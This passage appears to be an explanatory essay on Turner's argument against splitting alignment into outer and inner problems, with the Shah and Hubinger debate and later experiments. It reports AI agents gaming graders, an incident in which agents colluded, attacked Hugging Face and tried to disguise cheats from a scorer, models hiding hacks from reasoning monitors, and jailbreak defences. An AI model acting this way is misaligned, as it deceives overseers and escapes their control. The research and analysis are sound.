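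Turner also worries that trying to get such guarantees could do harm. Adversarial training searches for situations in which a model misbehaves and then penalizes it there. Suppose an AI cares about people, and the search finds a situation in which it leaves the lab without permission because it wrongly believes that someone outside is dying and there is no time to ask. The penalty makes the AI less likely to help the next time it thinks someone is dying, so training has made an aligned AI less aligned. Turner presented this as an intuition about hidden downsides, not as a case against adversarial training. Some designers would want the AI to stay in the lab even then, and the penalty would train the behavior they want.

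Evan Hubinger, who helped coin the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment", had already identified a mistaken assumption behind them, that designers should first find a loss function that matches their aims and then train a model to pursue it. He gave Turner a looser definition, that the model should have the goal the reward describes. Turner tested this definition on an AI that runs through mazes to reach gold coins. A person watches through one-way glass and presses a reward button when the AI seems to have touched the coin. The AI could fool this person by replacing the glass with a convincing video. But if training produces an AI whose goal is to get gold coins, it has no reason to fool the person, so the flaw in the grading does no harm.

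Turner wrote a dialogue that Hubinger called a reasonable representation. In it, Hubinger agrees that designers don't strictly have to worry about adversarial inputs under this definition. He thinks they should in practice, because they would need more reward data to rule out an AI that also wants silver coins, and perhaps to discourage deception. Turner thought this version was compatible with some shard theory accounts of training. The two still disagreed about how good the rewards must be for training to produce the AI that wants gold coins.

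### Whether a wrong value is as bad as a wrong score

Shah made that disagreement the center of his criticism. He argued that every way of aligning an AI has to pass information about what is good from people to the AI, and that this can go wrong. The mother who wants a hardworking son might get one who values difficulty itself, signs up for harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Designers might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward a plan that produced them, which would give the AI a shard that favors pictures. Or they might reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, and it might later fill the universe with clear quartz. Turner had stressed that shards do the optimizing and aren't its target, but Shah replied that this is why a wrong shard is dangerous.

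Turner answered that an AI with Shah's current values would do about as well as one with the values Shah would hold after ideal reflection, so values don't have to be perfect. Shah agreed with the comparison. But the comparison assumes that the AI already has Shah's values, and giving it those values is the hard part.

Foster defended Turner by separating how the intended agent makes decisions from how designers train it. Training can go wrong with either design, but a grader-optimizer also needs a grader that its actor can't exploit. An AI successfully trained to care about diamonds tries to make diamonds, while an actor successfully trained to care about a grader's scores still has an incentive to fool the grader. Foster saw no reason why "diamond" should be much harder for an AI to learn than "the grader".

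Shah granted that one problem is better than two, other things being equal, but denied that these two are separate. He argued that designers who can't judge an AI's plans accurately will reward some of them by mistake and instill the wrong values. If they can judge plans accurately, they already have a grader that the actor can't fool, so solving the first problem also solves the second. Shah called this argument loose and acknowledged that an 80% solution to evaluation might be enough to instill values, while a grader-optimizer would need one better than 99%.

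Turner was mostly claiming that an evaluator could easily be good enough for training an AI but useless against a grader-optimizer. Training uses the evaluator to judge a limited number of things the AI has actually done, whereas a grader-optimizer looks for the evaluator's errors among all the plans it can think of. Turner's side has the stronger argument on this step, provided that mistakes made in training don't leave behind a shard like the one for pictures.

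Foster thought the deeper problem was to understand the reasons behind an AI's decisions. If designers could read those reasons, they could reinforce only the right ones, even when the plans themselves were too complicated to judge. Shah was willing to call that accurate evaluation, and Foster agreed that it isn't obvious which design is more promising. Foster still preferred values-executors, arguing that even with tools for reading an AI's reasons, a grader-optimizer would need an outside restraint that it didn't want to keep, so designers might as well use the tools to shape what the AI wants.

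If forced to choose, Shah leaned toward grader-optimizers, because people often don't know what they want an AI to want. They may want it to do some scientific work and nothing else, or to help them figure out what they value, and he thought values-executors suit such tasks poorly. He also expected most AI systems of the near future to pursue their goals directly, whatever methods produced them, so he thought the distinction had little effect on what researchers should work on. Turner thought it would be stunning if researchers gave up their old picture of motivation and kept the same priorities. He wanted less work on graders that nobody can exploit, and more on how each update changes a network.

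### Rewards for what happens in training

One reader of the December post agreed that a reward needn't be right about bizarre inputs, such as a pattern of lights and clicks that brainwashes people into kicking puppies. But the reader thought it had to be right about the new situations that training keeps producing and that follow naturally from how the world works. The AI might hide a diamond from the evaluation system, someone might show it cubic zirconia by accident, or the software might freeze for a few minutes. Each error would shift the AI's values a little. The reader expected many concepts to be close to the intended one, with nothing to pull the AI back to it.

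Turner replied that even if all this were true, designers would still have avoided the enormous task of robust grading. Only the rewards the AI receives can change it, so it doesn't matter how the reward function would score situations that never arise. He also doubted that a more robust reward function was the natural remedy, since designers might get one and still fail.

Turner's reply reduces the problem but does not remove it. A capable AI can strongly influence which situations arise during training, and if its values already differ slightly from the intended ones, it may steer toward cases where the reward is wrong. His argument therefore depends heavily on his hope that good values form early.

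A later reviewer of the post accepted that loss shapes a network's computations and doesn't set its goal, but thought this made alignment harder, because designers can write down a reward function but have little control over the values that training produces. The reviewer expected training, by default, to produce a bizarre set of values that nobody could predict from the training setup.

Turner admits that designers control rewards much better than they control learned values. But he replies that the standard strategy has the same difficulty, because training would also have to give an actor that cares only about its grader a precise internal structure, and nobody has described that structure in detail. This is a fair reply to defenders of the standard strategy, but it doesn't answer the reviewer, who could say that designers can't yet carry out either approach. Turner accepted that the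 chisel view needed to produce results, and said he would become more pessimistic if it hadn't led to experimentally confirmed insights within about a year.

### Later defenses of the split

Some researchers kept the two-part division in a different form. One proposed that designers first find a way to score whole policies so that any nearly optimal policy is good, and then find a policy that is provably close to optimal. This researcher agreed with Turner that an AI doesn't have to internalize the objective. But the score would have to cover what a policy does in rare states that never come up in training, so the proposal still requires robustness and relies on formal models of the world to achieve it.

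Steven Byrnes uses "outer misalignment" and "inner misalignment" to sort failures in AI systems whose reward depends only on their outward behavior. The first means the AI did the wrong thing and got rewarded anyway, and the second means it did the right thing for the wrong reasons. Byrnes endorses the title of Turner's post and doesn't expect two separate solutions, but he finds it useful to know which kind of failure has happened.

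Hubinger went furthest in revising the distinction between outer and inner alignment, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic. He defines outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of making sure that models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check. Neither definition requires a model to optimize its loss function, so Turner's objection to that strategy mostly doesn't apply to them. Shah's point about evaluation still applies to outer alignment, since people can't reliably reward good behavior they can't recognize.

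Hubinger thought that AI had not really posed the outer problem yet, because people could still understand what models were doing by reading transcripts. He thought developers had met the inner problem only in an easy form, with misaligned behavior they could readily detect. In 2025 he still worried most about heavy reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because it could reward models for pursuing power and resources. In early 2024 he had put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this source at 20–25%.

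One of Hubinger's proposed remedies is close to Turner's approach. Developers would teach a model about all the good traits they want it to have, reward only the traits that are easiest to check, and hope the model develops the others too. Hubinger wants this as a margin of safety, alongside better ways to oversee work that people can't judge on their own.

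## What experiments on trained models show

Turner had set a deadline of about a year for the chisel view to lead to an experimentally confirmed insight, as a test of the view's usefulness rather than its truth. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, he added that loss would still shape networks as the view describes even if researchers learned nothing from it.

The one-year deadline passed in December 2023. Turner moved to Google DeepMind, and his research after 2022 included steering vectors, which alter a finished model and so reveal little about how training forms values. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat from examples that contained no cheating. In a comment that didn't mention the deadline, Turner called this a win for the chisel view. He said the view had let him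 predict the result, though less precisely than the experiment later showed it.

Most of the evidence since 2022 concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training or testing without doing the intended task. A hack alone doesn't show why the model did it. The model may want the score, as evaluation-child would, or training may have strengthened habits that happen to include hacking.

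### Whether trained agents pursue the score

Turner thought agents probably wouldn't end up caring mainly about their own reward. The most detailed evidence against this comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI had given many agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests how well they exploit software flaws, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked rather than stealing the answers.

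The agents hardly needed to steal answers by then. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary of the report that the agents had developed a universal cheat for the benchmark within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. They believed the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, so they looked for ways to disguise the record of what they had done. METR found that the scorer made no such check.

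The agents behaved much like evaluation-child. They could already produce the answers, but they put their effort into the procedure that would judge them. The grader they were working against didn't exist in the form they imagined, which Turner's definition of a grader-optimizer allows for.

Other details fit less well. Some agents risked failing their task by running experiments to get information for the other agents, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have little reason to do. LessWrong readers of the report pointed out that some of these agents had nearly used up their budgets or thought their runs were already spoiled, so they may have had little to lose. One agent recognized the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

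The tasks may explain much of this behavior. As one LessWrong reader noted, under the instructions an agent would fail if it used any flaw other than the intended one, and by METR's estimate 30–40% of the target programs could not be exploited through the intended flaw. An agent that only wanted to complete its task would often have had no honest way to do so, and would then have behaved much like an agent that wanted the score.

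Separating the two motives would require running the same model with different instructions or a different scorer. The investigators couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved and restricted access to it. They also relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and that model had played a minor part in the incident.

On balance, the incident is evidence against Turner's expectation about what ordinary training produces, but it supports his warning about what grader-optimizers would do. His advice to designers not to build such agents is not enough if training sometimes produces something similar without anyone choosing it.

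Google's evidence is milder. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. A model whose main aim was a high grade would probably have tried more often. But a capable model with that aim might try only when it expected to get away with it, and Google can count only the attempts it noticed.

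A more controlled result favors Turner. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the Chinese model Kimi both hacked reliably in training. They also cheated in some unfamiliar settings, such as a test in which a model can beat the chess program Stockfish by breaking the rules. But the hacking carried over only partly. The models sometimes didn't take shortcuts that were obvious to the researchers, and they generally didn't try very hard to exploit a new environment.

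A grader-optimizer, meaning a model that aims for whatever its grader scores highly, would not pass up an obvious shortcut to a high score. The models' behavior looks more like the product of shards, learned motivations that are active in situations resembling training and weak elsewhere. But the models may not have been capable enough to pursue scores consistently, or longer training might have turned their habit of pursuing scores into a more general aim.

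### Honest answers and a dishonest model

Even if training doesn't usually produce grader-optimizers, designers need to know what their rewards will produce. Shah objected that designers who can't evaluate an AI accurately will instill the wrong values by mistake. Azarbal and colleagues studied a case in which every answer was evaluated correctly.

The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each came with several test cases, one of them wrong. A program could pass every test only with a hack that handled the wrong case separately. When told to pass the tests even if that required such a hack, the model used one 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, discarded the hacks an automated judge had caught, and checked the rest by hand, finding two or three more. This left 146 honest solutions.

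They then trained one copy of the model on these solutions with the instruction to pass the tests included, and another copy without it. On new problems of the same kind, the first copy hacked less than the model had before training, and the second hacked significantly more.

The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each solution. In half of these passages the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it identified one as incorrect. In one passage, the model considers building a workaround for the bad tests but then writes the correct program. When the instruction that would prompt such thoughts is absent, the model learns to have them unprompted, and it sometimes acts on them when solving a new problem.

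This result favors the chisel view. If training only selected for what the labels reward, we would expect less hacking, since every rewarded program was honest.

The result is weaker evidence for Turner's broader claim. One reader distinguished between lines of reasoning and the computations inside the network. Few dispute that training on a written line of reasoning makes that reasoning more common. But training pushes the network toward whatever computation most easily produces the same text, which may differ from the computation that originally produced it. Another reader guessed that the effect would mostly vanish if the researchers trained on the programs without the reasoning. Azarbal agreed that this would be a very useful experiment.

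The labels were also perfectly accurate only for the final programs. Anyone grading the reasoning as well would have marked some of it down. So Shah could accept the result and say the evaluation wasn't accurate enough.

The effect also depends on how much the model hacked before training. When Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same solutions without the instruction, GPT-4o hacked more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with, hacked less. All of them hacked more than after training with the instruction included. Honest answers seem to make a model more honest, while suspicious reasoning tends to make it less honest. The researchers observed this effect only in one programming environment and a multiple-choice variant of it, and they think it is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today.

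Turner's test required an insight that people wouldn't have had without the chisel view, and readers disagreed about whether this was one. One objected that people had discussed AIs that earn high reward for the wrong reasons long before 2022. Another said that earlier experimenters had already produced bad behavior from perfect labels. A third thought Turner still deserved most of the credit, because the hard part was thinking of an experiment that would turn out to be interesting, even if many people could have guessed the result once they heard the setup. If the third reader is right, the chisel view did pass the test, though more than a year late.

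The method also works in reverse. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes a technique called recontextualization, which comes from *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, another paper that Azarbal and Turner worked on. Researchers generate answers with a prompt that brings out good behavior, then train the model as if it had given those answers to a prompt that asked for bad behavior. Turner hoped for this kind of result, since it improves behavior without a better grader. But designers have to know what the bad behavior is before they can write a prompt that asks for it, so they still need some ability to judge.

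### A penalty on the wrong thing

If suspicious reasoning makes a model worse, an obvious remedy is to penalize it. Google did something like this by accident. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results:

- Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
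- Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave more hacks unmentioned. If the 26% figure is a fair measure of how much hacking grew, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks fell by only about a tenth.

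The penalty was meant to teach the model not to take shortcuts, but the model learned to write about them less instead. Turner would expect something like this, because he sees reward as a chisel that shapes how a model thinks.

But the result fits the more common view of training equally well. A LessWrong reader of METR's report described the general problem that if training penalizes visible hacks and rewards finished tasks, the best-scoring behavior is a concealed hack. The result also illustrates FAR.AI's argument that training itself can act as the adversary. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted Google's figures alongside a comparison in which Gemini models controlled their written reasoning better than OpenAI's models did, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

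Together, the two experiments leave Turner's program with a practical difficulty. Azarbal noted that the perfect-labels result seems to be a reason to train against a monitor that detects suspicious intentions in a model's reasoning, which researchers widely regard as the one thing they must not do. Google's run is an example of why, since grading a model's reasons can make them harder to see. Foster hopes to reinforce only the right reasons, but that seems to require either a way of reading them other than the model's own account, or a way of training on that account that doesn't reward concealment.

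### How far reward hacking spreads

An environment that rewards hacks is a clear example of a flawed training signal. Turner's argument depends on how much of the model's character the flaw changes. If one kind of bad reward corrupts the model's whole character, designers need nearly perfect grading after all, though for a different reason than the one Turner attacked.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found basically no misalignment in its models beyond the hacking itself, both when they were asked about themselves and when they were tested as agents. Of the results here, this one best supports the claim that a flawed reward signal can leave good values in place. But it comes from two models whose good values came from earlier training, so it isn't evidence that bad rewards can create such values.

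Other researchers have found more spread from reward hacking to other kinds of misalignment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, found some such spread in a follow-up to a 2025 Anthropic study of the same question.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* measured a narrower kind of spread, from hacks that do little harm to hacks that do a lot. Finetuning models on low-harm hacks raised successful hacking from 28% to 78% on tasks where it caused serious harm. Finetuning only on tasks with no oversight also raised the rate of hacks that required the model to evade oversight, from 23% to 50%. The spread was greater in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

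This favors Shah, since a designer who mistakenly rewards a harmless hack may get a model that also commits harmful ones, and the mistake may matter more in more capable models. But the low-harm study used similarly structured synthetic tasks, so a model could carry the habit from one task to another without having acquired a general desire for high scores. Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini also hacked successfully, with no finetuning by the researchers, on more than half of the tasks that required both serious harm and evasion.

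Newer models seem to do better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Developers may have learned to give better training signals. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*, which examined security incidents involving the company's own agents, found no single root cause. But it found that biased reasoning had decreased across successive production models, and it suggested updated training environments as a possible explanation. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed that misalignment this severe was present. The company has since added tests for the same behavior, including a security exercise with no permitted solution.

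If the hypothesis is right, both Turner and Shah could cite it. Turner would point out that developers made progress by changing what training reinforces, without a grader that withstands a superintelligence. Shah could answer that they did so by finding and fixing errors in the evaluation. Google's result also makes a drop in detected hacking somewhat weaker evidence that hacking itself has dropped.

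### Attacks from outside

Turner has also worked with Shah and others at Google DeepMind on resistance to hostile prompts. That work concerns outside attackers, so it doesn't test his 2022 argument or show that he has backed away from it.

Irpan and colleagues start with a model that refuses a harmful request when someone asks directly, but complies when the request is wrapped in, say, a role-playing game. They record the direct refusal and train the model to give the same response to the wrapped version. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, this cut the success rate of attacks on one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful.

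A second method trains the model's internal activations, rather than its words, to be the same for both versions of a request. It did about as well as the first method against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, but worse against jailbreaks. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 38.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for the first method. However, the second method left the model more willing to answer harmless requests. The researchers had expected it either to be too difficult or to work much better, since it acts more directly on how the model processes the request, but neither happened.

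The comparison has some bearing on the chisel view. In sycophancy experiments on a smaller model, training on words pushed the internal activations for the two versions further apart, even though the behavior became more alike. The two methods produced similar behavior through different internal processes. Designers may therefore know what behavior they reinforced without knowing what the training produced inside the model, which is a problem if they want to shape values through training and predict the result.

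Both methods also require a model that already behaves well in some situations, and can only extend that behavior to more of them. The researchers kept only requests that the model already refused when asked directly, because consistency training could otherwise have made the model consistently unsafe.
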